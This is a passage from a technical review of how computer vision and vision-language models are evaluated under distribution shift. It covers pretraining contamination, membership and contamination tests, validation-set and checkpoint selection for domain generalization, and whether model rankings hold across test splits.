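Several of the same researchers then tried to remove the style itself. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) defines natural images as those with fine-grained texture, mainly photographs, and renditions as those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and paintings. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the 200 million images.

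The classifiers accepted an image only at a confidence level where 98% of their decisions on labelled validation images were right. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Most images were too uncertain to classify and were discarded. Applying the same classifiers to the earlier study's most heavily pruned collection showed that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions.

The team trained CLIP from scratch on the natural images alone and, separately, on two other collections of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets. The last column leaves out images that didn't belong, such as photographs in a set of paintings.

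| Pretraining data (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

A model pretrained without renditions was less than half as accurate on the cleaned rendition tests as one pretrained on a random sample. Its accuracy on natural images was almost the same, so it wasn't worse at everything. Swapping 13 million natural images for renditions was enough to restore the score (middle row), so the random sample's advantage didn't come from the many ambiguous images, such as collages, that it also contains.

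Shared style therefore matters far more than copies for these tests. Removing the closest look-alikes lowered accuracy by about 5 points on sketches, while removing nearly all renditions lowered it by about 19 points on the uncleaned tests. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different amounts of data and averaged over different tests. The ratio between the natural-only and random-sample scores stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests it would hold for larger collections, though the study included none.

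The natural-only model learned something that carried over to drawings, as 17.8% is well above guessing among hundreds of classes. That figure may be slightly too high, because at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million "natural" images could be something else.

### What can testers do when the pretraining data are secret?

Both experiments required access to the pretraining images. Many developers don't publish theirs, so testers have to either look for contamination without that access or collect test images that the model can't have seen.

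**Images dated after training** are the simplest choice. Radford and colleagues could rule out copies of two test sets because the images in them were newer than CLIP's training data. But new photographs also differ from old ones in subject and camera, so a lower score on them may be due to those differences. The date also no longer rules out copies once a later model trains on a newer copy of the web. Anyone can download *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark designed to be out-of-distribution for web-scale models, so it could end up in later training data. And a recent date rules out only copies, so a new sketch can still resemble sketches the model was trained on.

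**Private test sets** remain useful for longer if both the images and the labels are private. The test labels for COCO, a popular collection of everyday scenes, stay on a server that scores submissions. But the test images are public, and Ramos and colleagues found copies or near-copies of 4.6% of COCO's test samples in LAION. If everything is secret, outsiders can't check the labels. Sending the images to a closed model also gives its developer a copy.

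**Membership tests** are meant to detect from a model's answers whether a particular image was in its training data. They typically have the model describe the image and measure its confidence in each word, on the assumption that it will be more confident about images it was trained on. Early results looked good, with AUROCs above 0.8 (guessing gives 0.5).

Those results came from a flawed comparison. One standard benchmark used COCO photographs collected before 2014 as the "seen" images and photographs posted to Flickr after 2024 as the "unseen" ones. In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier that separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99 without using the model under test. When they compared two groups of images that had both been in training, some membership tests still separated them, with AUROCs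 of up to 0.91.

When Zhu and colleagues drew the seen and unseen images from COCO's training and test splits, no membership test scored above 0.60 on any of four models. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, using 6,000 images and a model whose training data were entirely public. After they matched the seen and unseen images, the leading tests did about as well as guessing.

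One reason is that large models often see each image only once, which leaves little trace. Zhu and colleagues found that membership tests become feasible if the model trained on the images for many rounds, or if the tester has the original captions or tests a whole set of images at once. Testing whole sets still requires matched images, however. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its set-level tests assume the reference images and the suspect images come from the same distribution.

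**Order tests** look for signs that a model has memorized a benchmark's text. A model trained on a benchmark file may assign the questions and answers a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared the published order with 10,000 random ones. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about medical images, the test flagged all five audited models but not the control, BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no known training on medical questions.

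On another benchmark, PathVQA, the order test flagged one of the audited models but also the control, BLIP-2, probably because the published file groups questions from the same source. Two other detectors, both based on how easily a model predicts each answer, gave the same signal for BLIP-2 as for the medical models. Xu and colleagues concluded that neither of these two detectors is reliable on its own.

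They also searched 1.85 million published medical figures for copies of test images. For SLAKE, a benchmark of scans and X-rays, one encoder flagged 19.8% of the images as copies and another flagged 4.2%. Of the 20 different images flagged, at most one was a true copy. The others matched images of the same view in a different patient, so these matches again reflected shared style.

Altered images test whether a model is reading the picture or recalling the answer. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to change a detail, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, so that a different answer became correct. They then trained models on the benchmark questions to see whether the method would detect the contamination.

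| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, not trained on the test | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, three rounds on the test | 99.0% | 56.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, not trained on the test | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, three rounds on the test | 50.7% | 37.0% |

The method detected every contaminated model in this comparison, including those that had seen the test only once, but it might miss milder cases. The altered questions are much easier (clean models score 16 to 32 points higher on them), and the method flags a model only if its score falls. A model that had memorised a few answers could still score higher on the altered version and go undetected. Park and colleagues also contaminated their models by fine-tuning, so nobody knows how well the method detects a test image seen once among billions in pretraining.

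### Is broad exposure a fair advantage?

Some models are meant to be used on familiar images, such as the printed forms an office receives every month. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) argues similarly that, because the internet contains so much, a model could fairly realistically see the same image in pretraining and in use. This argument doesn't apply to a hospital's new X-rays, which won't be on the web.

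The argument is stronger for styles. A publisher sorting its archive of drawings benefits from a model that has seen millions of drawings. If the archive resembles the rendition tests, the relevant score is that of the model trained on ordinary web data, because the publisher would never use the natural-only model, which scored 22%.

Adapting CLIP to a particular dataset can make it less robust, though. Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features with 16 labelled photographs per ImageNet class. The classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust on shifted test sets. A publisher that adapts CLIP to its own photographs should therefore test the adapted model on drawings again.

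A high score on sketches is also weak evidence that the model will do well on a style missing from its pretraining data. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in CLIP's pretraining data. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, which was worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. They called it naive to assume that a large and varied enough training set would make all data effectively in-distribution.

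Training on many styles may still help a model with a new one. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures and found that it generalised to unseen domains only when the training domains were diverse. To measure that ability, researchers need to know which styles the model has already seen, and only the developer can find that out if the pretraining data is secret.

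## Which validation set should be used when the test images will differ?

When the test images come from a new hospital, validating on images from familiar hospitals can lead a developer to choose a model that is less accurate on the test. Developers usually train a network several times with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. They save copies of each network, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. Suppose setting A gives 95% on held-out images from familiar hospitals and 70% at the new one, while setting B gives 94% and 78%. A developer who validates on the familiar hospitals will choose A and report 70%. With validation images more like the new hospital's, the developer might choose B and report 78%.

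The choice of when to stop training can by itself greatly reduce the gain from specialised training techniques. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared checkpoints within the same training runs, using motion-sensor data rather than images. In one test setting, stopping when accuracy on the training sources peaked kept only about 53% of the gain these techniques could have brought, and in another it kept 26%.

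### Three rules for choosing a model

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways of choosing the validation set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software test bed with seven image collections, each made up of several domains. They trained networks on all but one domain, tested them on the remaining one, and tried 20 random settings for every training method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

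1. **Training-domain validation** holds out a fifth of the images from every training domain, pools them and keeps the model with the highest accuracy. It assumes that the test images are similar to the training images.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains several networks with each setting, leaves a different training domain out of each, and measures accuracy on the missing domain. The setting with the best average wins, and the developer trains it again on all the training domains. This assumes that the test domain comes from the same population of domains as the others.
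3. **Test-domain validation**, also known as the oracle, chooses by accuracy on labelled images from the test domain itself.

The table gives test accuracy for plain training, which minimises the average error on the training images. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Rule | All seven collections | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
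| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Leaving a domain out for validation looks weak mostly because of Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. It has only three domains. One is held out for testing and another for validation, so each network trains on a single domain and cannot learn that colour is unreliable. On the other six datasets, the three rules differ by two points.

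Plain training did as well as the eight specialised methods in the study, none of which beat its average accuracy by more than one point under any of the three rules. Plain training also beat the best published result on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by 85.7% to 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning explain this, so some of the progress earlier papers reported may have come from unequal tuning.

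The choice of rule can change which method appears better. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features with a stable relation to the label, scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST under the first rule and 70.2% under the third. Plain training scored 52.0% and 58.5%. Tuning the new method on the test domain and plain training on the training domains would therefore show a gain of 18 points, although there is no gain when both use the first rule.

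The third rule gives an optimistic figure because it uses labels that a developer facing a new domain doesn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the advantage by checking each setting only once, at the end of training, and by measuring the final score on other images from the test domain. Their 68.9% is therefore a reasonable estimate for somebody who can choose a model using labelled target images, and too high for anybody else. They don't accept it as a benchmark result, but researchers still choose models this way. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that every method in one of its comparisons reported the accuracy of models chosen with target labels.

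### Making the validation images as different as possible

Napoli and White designed their MMD split for this problem. It divides the development images into training and validation sets whose embeddings are as far apart as possible. They argue that a setting that does well on the most dissimilar validation images available should also cope better with an unseen shift.

They tested this on five image collections and one of humpback whale recordings. On Camelyon17, the whale recordings and SVIRO (pictures of car back seats), they trained with CORAL, which makes the features of different domains statistically alike. On VLCS (everyday objects from four datasets), PACS and TerraIncognita (wildlife at four camera locations), they used DANN, which trains a network so that a second network can't tell the domains apart. DANN also received unlabelled images from the test domain.

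The first column shows the average test-domain accuracy of models chosen with each validation set. The second shows the average for models trained on the same images but chosen with labelled images from the test domain.

| Validation set | Its own choice | Oracle's choice, same training images | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7% | 80.1% | 5.4 |
| Random, with pairs of images blended | 75.2% | 79.9% | 4.7 |
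| One domain left out | 75.6% | 76.9% | 1.3 |
| MMD split, Gaussian kernel | 77.0% | 80.2% | 3.2 |
| MMD split, linear kernel | 77.7% | 80.4% | 2.7 |

Choosing the validation set with the linear MMD split raised accuracy by 3.0 points overall compared with choosing it at random. The gains were largest on VLCS (70.7% to 76.9%), TerraIncognita (38.7% to 43.0%) and Camelyon17 (84.0% to 87.2%). The linear MMD split also did better than holding out a whole domain for validation, but that difference is within the margin of error.

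The second column shows that the MMD split helped by improving the choice of setting, since its training sets were no better than random ones. The column also suggests that leaving a domain out is a better way to choose than its accuracy implies. That rule came closest to the best choice available to it, but its networks had one domain fewer to learn from, which lowered their accuracy by about three points. Retraining with the chosen setting on all the domains, as in DomainBed, lets the final model learn from the omitted domain too.

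The 76.9% on VLCS came from a version of the MMD split that also kept each domain's share the same in both sets, which requires records of where images came from. Without that constraint, the split needs no such records, which is one of its advantages, but the linear version scored 72.4% and the Gaussian version 75.1%.

Napoli and White also checked whether a greater distance between training and validation images went with higher test accuracy. Across the five kinds of split, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) was between 0.7 and 1.0 on five collections and −0.6 on PACS. Five points are very few, and only the perfect correlation on Camelyon17 is statistically significant. Even there, the two orders no longer match when two further versions of the split are added. One of these had an MMD of 0.183 and leaving out a hospital had an MMD of 0.014, but both led to an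 accuracy of 85.6%. The mostly positive correlations are encouraging, but they don't justify choosing a validation set by its MMD alone.

### When all the training images come from one source

A developer with photographs from a single source has no second domain to leave out. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) create one by altering the validation images. They took all 76 transformations in a standard image library, which come in ten groups. They then made ten altered copies of every held-out image, each with a random transformation from a different group.

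They then used the altered set to choose the training method and learning rate for seven combinations of dataset and network, with more than 4,500 trained models. The chosen models were 15.4% more accurate, in relative terms, than those chosen on unaltered images, and on average reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best choice in hindsight. When they chose only the learning rate this way, the gain was 1.6%, or one percentage point. A poor learning rate usually lowers accuracy on ordinary validation images too, but a method that helps only on unfamiliar images may show no benefit there.

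One comparison covered published methods trained on the photographs in PACS and tested on its paintings, cartoons and sketches. On unaltered validation photographs, most of the methods seemed no better than plain training. Choosing a method using altered validation photographs instead led to one that was 22.2 points more accurate on the test images.

The altered images do not fairly represent unseen conditions if the network has trained on the same alterations. The team saw this with one published method, whose validation score was too high. To avoid this, they train with half of the transformation groups and validate with the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. After choosing the settings, they train the final network with all the groups.

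Many of these tests suit the approach unusually well because blurring or recolouring a photograph removes texture and keeps shape, much as a drawing does, and the team's own candidate methods emphasise shape. But the approach also worked on Camelyon17, where the training images came from three hospitals and the test images from two others. The variant chosen using altered images scored 93.6%, compared with 86.4% for plain training. Another of the team's variants would have scored 94.4%.

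### Could a shifted validation set make the choice worse?

A validation set designed to reflect an expected change in the test images could still lead developers to choose a poor model if the choice is noisy or the set reflects the wrong change. For example, developers might prepare for new stain colours and then find that the new hospital uses a different scanner.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, ran the most direct test of this objection. He developed a rule on two collections, VLCS and Office-Home, and fixed it before trying it on two others. The rule takes 64 settings and keeps the 16 with the best ordinary validation accuracy. Among those it picks the highest value of

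average accuracy on left-out domains − standard deviation of those accuracies

so that a setting loses credit for doing well on some domains and badly on others. On the 14 test domains of TerraIncognita and SVIRO, the rule's choices were 0.1 points more accurate than those of ordinary validation, giving the two collections equal weight. The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to +1.0. Accuracy rose on five domains and fell on nine, with a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 points in one car model.

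Each of the 14 chosen settings scored higher on the left-out training domains than the setting it replaced, but only five scored higher on the test domain. Noise may be part of the reason, because in 11 of the 14 cases the chosen setting did better in some training runs and worse in others, though the runs differed only in their random seeds. Each accuracy on a left-out domain also comes from a network trained on one fewer domain than the final model, and the best settings for that network may be different.

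These results seem to conflict with the three-point gain from the MMD split. Zaveri didn't test that split, but a more likely reason for the difference is that his experiments left less room for improvement. On the development collections, where he measured all 64 settings on the test domains, the ordinary choice was on average only 0.9 points below the best. Napoli and White deliberately chose combinations of data and training method for which a random validation set led to poor settings, and those settings fell 5.4 points short. DANN is especially sensitive to its settings. A better validation set can recover only the accuracy that a bad choice would have lost, and that loss is often small with plain training of a pretrained network.

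*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) covers networks that outline polyps and tumours. In five of six searches, the setting that did best on familiar images was outperformed by another setting on at least one shifted test set. But in the polyp search for which the paper gives averages, the setting that did best on familiar images also had the highest average over three shifted sets.

No rule for choosing a checkpoint from the training domains alone can be right every time, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. If two checkpoints give different answers to some image, there could be one target domain that consists entirely of that image, with the first checkpoint's answer as the correct label, and another in which the second checkpoint's answer is correct. The developer sees the same training data in both cases, so a fixed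 rule makes the same choice and is wrong in one of them. Real shifts are seldom this extreme, and a rule can still do well on the kinds of shift that occur.

Liu and colleagues also tried taking all the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy and choosing the one whose predicted probabilities best fitted the validation labels. Over 360 training runs, accuracy on the test domains barely changed (+0.2 points, with an interval that includes zero), but the probabilities became more reliable. Excluding the less accurate checkpoints first is essential. When the team chose by calibration error alone on Office-Home, they got the untrained network in about 95% of runs, because its low confidence matched its accuracy of around 2%.

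### Unlabelled images from the target

Often a hospital can supply thousands of its own scans but nobody has time to label them. One approach is to keep the labelled validation images from the training source and give more weight to those that resemble the target. If p(x) is the frequency of an image in the source and q(x) its frequency in the target, the weight is w(x) = q(x) / p(x). Averaging over the source then gives

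average of w(x) × error(x) = sum of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × error(x) = sum of q(x) × error(x)

which is the error on the target. In the first section's example, the model was 95% accurate on day images and 60% accurate on night images. If the validation set is 90% day images and the target has equal numbers of both, each day image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each night image a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted accuracy is 77.5%, the right answer for the target, without a single target label.

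The frequencies are unknown in practice, so *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) estimates the weights with a classifier that distinguishes source images from target images, like the earlier check for unplanned shifts. If the classifier gives an image a probability t of coming from the target, the image's weight is t / (1 − t), multiplied by the number of source images over the number of target images.

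Weighting works only under covariate shift, and only if every kind of target image also occurs in the source. The weighted score can also be noisy. With 180 day and 20 night images, the 20 night images determine half of the weighted score, and its standard error is 5.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the unweighted score. You et al. reduce the noise by computing the weights from the network's embeddings, where source and target usually differ less than in the raw images.

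Other selectors use only the model's outputs on the target images. Some give higher scores to confident answers spread over many classes. Others measure how well the model's predicted labels match the natural clusters in its embeddings. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 selectors on 21 shifts. The correlation between a selector's score and test accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65. The best selector, a clustering measure, led to an average accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 65.6% for plain accuracy on labelled source images and 69.9% for the oracle. The best selectors worked better on target images that the model had not used for adaptation, so it is worth holding some target images back even when they have no labels.

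A bad selector can choose a version of a model that is far less accurate than the original. One experiment on Office-Home adapted networks to the target images without using the source images. For one adaptation method, four selectors chose versions with accuracy below 2%, although the candidates included the original network, which had 56.5%.

Newer selectors haven't solved the problem. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 models for 11 medical tasks, such as moving from one hospital's chest X-rays to another's, and tried 13 label-free selectors. The most accurate model for each task averaged 84.5%. Even the best selector for each task chose models that were 6.4 points less accurate on average, and no selector was reliable across tasks. A hospital without labels wouldn't know which selector to trust, so it would probably lose more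 accuracy than this.

Luck accounts for some of that gap, because the oracle picks the highest of more than a thousand scores on the same images used to measure its accuracy. In one brain-scan task, each fold has only about 78 test scans, so the highest score is bound to overstate accuracy. Luck matters much less in the chest X-ray tasks, which have thousands of images, yet one of them had the widest gap, 10.6 points. Xiong and colleagues narrowed the gap by combining the predictions of models chosen from every training method, and also by labelling a small number of target images.

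### What to use in each situation

If labelled target images are available, the developer should use some to choose the model and its settings and others to test it, keeping all images from the same patient or camera in the same set. A few hundred images can be enough to avoid a bad choice. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) cites a study that labelled 300 for this purpose. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of 300 independent images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.8 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a setting that is eight points worse, but too large to distinguish settings with similar accuracy.

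Some of the labelled images may be more useful for training than for validation. On Camelyon17, adding one slide from the test hospital to the training set raised accuracy by about 12 points, far more than any choice of validation set did in Napoli and White's experiments. If the model will later be used at other hospitals, the hospital whose images guided the choice of model no longer counts as new, so the test images should come from a different one.

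If the target images have no labels, the safest course is to label a few hundred of them, chosen at random. If that is impossible, weighted source accuracy is a sensible choice as long as the source contains every important kind of target image. If it doesn't, ordinary accuracy on held-out source images is a better default than an untested selection method that uses no target labels. The unadapted model should stay in use unless there is good evidence that the adapted one is better.

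If the developer has no target images, the default for plain training is a validation set pooled from all the training domains and split by patient or camera. Validating on a left-out domain or an MMD split is worth the extra work for training methods whose results depend heavily on their settings. The developer should average each setting's results over several training runs, then retrain with the chosen setting on all the images. If there is only one source, transformed validation images are the best available substitute, provided the network has not trained on the same transformations.

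## Do models keep their order when the split changes?

A developer can still choose the better of two networks when both scores are ten points too high, because the error is the same for both. Changing the split usually changes the scores, often by a lot, but model rankings have been much more stable, with some serious exceptions.

### A line through the models

Researchers compare the rankings by plotting each model as a dot, with its accuracy on an in-distribution test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a shifted test set on the vertical axis. If the dots form a rising line, the models rank in the same order on both tests, no matter how much their accuracy drops on the shifted one.

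For the models they tested on newly collected images, Recht and colleagues fitted these lines, in percentage points:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both the old and the new ImageNet images, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both. At the top, one network fell from first to third and another rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so the change in their order means little.

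A straight line through percentages can't hold at every accuracy, because the CIFAR-10 line would give a model with 40% accuracy a score below zero. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies the probit transform to both axes, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2.

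They trained more than 3,000 models and found that the dots often lay very close to a line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues' new set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
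| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. On CIFAR-10 it holds for older methods such as nearest neighbours as well as for deep networks. Training a network for longer or on more of the same images moved it along the same line.

### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a model that does better on shifted images may simply be a better model all round. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed measuring the distance above the line instead:

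effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy that the line predicts

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. On the ImageNet line above, the first should score 68.6% and the second 79.7%, so the first has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and the second −3.7. The second is still right more often on the shifted images, so a developer who cares only about those should choose it.

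Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Most were synthetic changes such as blur and noise, and seven were natural shifts using unmodified photographs or video frames. Models that were robust to synthetic changes often had no advantage on natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the accuracy predicted from its score on the original test set, while another trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy.

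Effective robustness can also rise while accuracy falls. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, images altered to fool them, averaged 6.7 points above the line on one test of neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Larger networks can look more robust for the same reason. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on changes of gradually increasing strength and found that larger networks lost less accuracy. Size no longer helped after the researchers adjusted for ordinary accuracy. In one family of networks, the adjusted correlation between size and accuracy on the shifted images was −0.36.

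### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model. Suppose the embeddings of two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier that looks along a direction θ of length 1 has a probit accuracy of θ·μ / σ. Now let the shift replace μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with γσ. The new probit accuracy is

(α / γ) × (θ·μ / σ) + (β / γσ) × θ·Δ

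The first term is the old probit accuracy times a constant that is the same for every model. The second term differs between models, but θ·Δ is typically only about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. With α/γ = 0.7, a model at 97.7% drops to about 91.9% and one at 84.1% drops to about 75.8%, so the models keep their order.

This depends on the shift being unrelated to the directions the models use. If the shift changes a feature that some models rely on heavily, θ·Δ can be large for those models and small for the others, and the order can change.

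### Where the order reverses

In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, a model's accuracy at familiar hospitals does not precisely predict its accuracy at a new one. Miller and colleagues' networks that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten rounds. In nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better at the hospitals used in training did worse at the new hospital.

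The models differed little in accuracy at the familiar hospitals, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. The accuracies of these classifiers at the familiar hospitals covered a much wider range. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose, then fell.

Earlier studies had usually plotted one finished version of each network. When Teney and colleagues did the same, keeping only the versions trained for ten rounds and pooling all ten networks, the dots formed a vertical band and the inverse relation disappeared. The reversal on Camelyon17 therefore matters most to a developer choosing between versions of one network, and is weaker evidence about how different networks rank.

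They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On two of these, the trade-off also appeared between training methods. One was waterbirds, a partly artificial dataset whose makers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds.

### Does a strong line mean a weak test?

A spurious cue is a feature that often appears with a label in the training images but is not part of what the label means. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes X-rays of collapsed lungs that often showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition after diagnosis, so a network that relies on tubes can miss the patients who still need one.

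Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with a strong line is unsuitable for testing whether models rely on such cues. Applied to the tubes, the argument runs as follows:

1. At the training hospital, a network that uses both the tube and the lung scores higher than one that uses the lung alone.
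2. If tubes go with the diagnosis about as closely at the test hospital, the tube-using network scores higher there too, and the dots form a rising line.
3. If many of the test patients have not had treatment yet, the tube misleads the network and its score falls below that of the other one.
4. A strong line therefore suggests that the cue never became harmful, so a high score on the benchmark is no evidence that a network ignores it.

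The cue doesn't have to reverse completely. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) shows that the same effect can occur when the cue becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

As an invented example, suppose one network ignores tubes and is right on 80% of all X-rays. Another is right on 95% of the X-rays where the tube points to the correct diagnosis and 40% of those where it points to the wrong one.

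| X-rays where the tube points the right way | Network that ignores tubes | Network that uses tubes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training hospital) | 80% | 89.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 70% | 80% | 78.5% |

The models change order only when the tube predicts the correct label on fewer than about 73% of the X-rays. At a test hospital where it does so on 80%, the network that fails on most of the misleading images still scores higher on the benchmark, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues would predict.

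Step 4 also requires the plotted networks to differ in how much they use the cue. If they all rely on it to a similar degree, the plot can show a rising line even when the cue greatly lowers accuracy. Suppose two networks both rely on tubes. One is right on 95% of X-rays where the tube points to the correct answer and 40% of those where it misleads, and the other is right on 90% and 30%. At a hospital where the tube misleads 90% of the time, they score 45.5% and 36%, so the better network is still ahead.

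A benchmark with a strong line can also be sound for comparing average accuracy. If the tube's presence or absence predicts the correct label on 80% of X-rays wherever the network will be used, the network that relies on the tube makes fewer mistakes there. But its average accuracy doesn't show that those mistakes fall on the patients with untreated lungs.

According to Stanford HAI, the researchers recommend giving priority to benchmarks where models' accuracies on the two test sets don't fall along a line. But Miller and colleagues suspect that on Camelyon17 the line may be missing because patches from the same slide are so similar that the test set acts like a far smaller one, which would scatter the accuracies by chance.

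### Groups hidden by the average

Accuracy on a whole shifted test set can correlate strongly with in-distribution accuracy even when the better models do worse on a large group of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained hundreds to thousands of models per collection and recorded which shifted images each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy. They measured the final correlations on models not used in the search.

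The table gives the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3. Each collection has a positive correlation when all its shifted images are included.

| Collection | Shifted images | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
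| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 on the subset. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images farthest from the training images in CLIP's embedding space generally did too, so an adversarial split based on distance would probably miss these failures.

MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, a news article about the study, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. This reversal holds for average accuracy over that subset of patients, not for every image in it. A smaller number of images on which the order strongly reverses, mixed with many on which all the models do about equally well, would give the same result.

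Wrong labels could also contribute, since correct answers are then marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the subsets aren't simply the hardest or worst-labelled images. They could still contain mislabelled images that only the better networks classify correctly. The researchers also found that the X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and some clinical findings, which is a reason to check those groups separately.

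### Rankings of pretrained models

The inverse subsets did not reverse the order of vision-language models that classified the images without further training. The models' correlations ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The usual division into familiar and shifted images doesn't apply to these models, because they hadn't trained specifically on either set or may have seen both on the web.

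Pretrained models can also follow a different line from models trained from scratch. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they followed a different one. A ranking that includes both pretrained and from-scratch networks can therefore change at new cameras, even if the order within each group stays the same.

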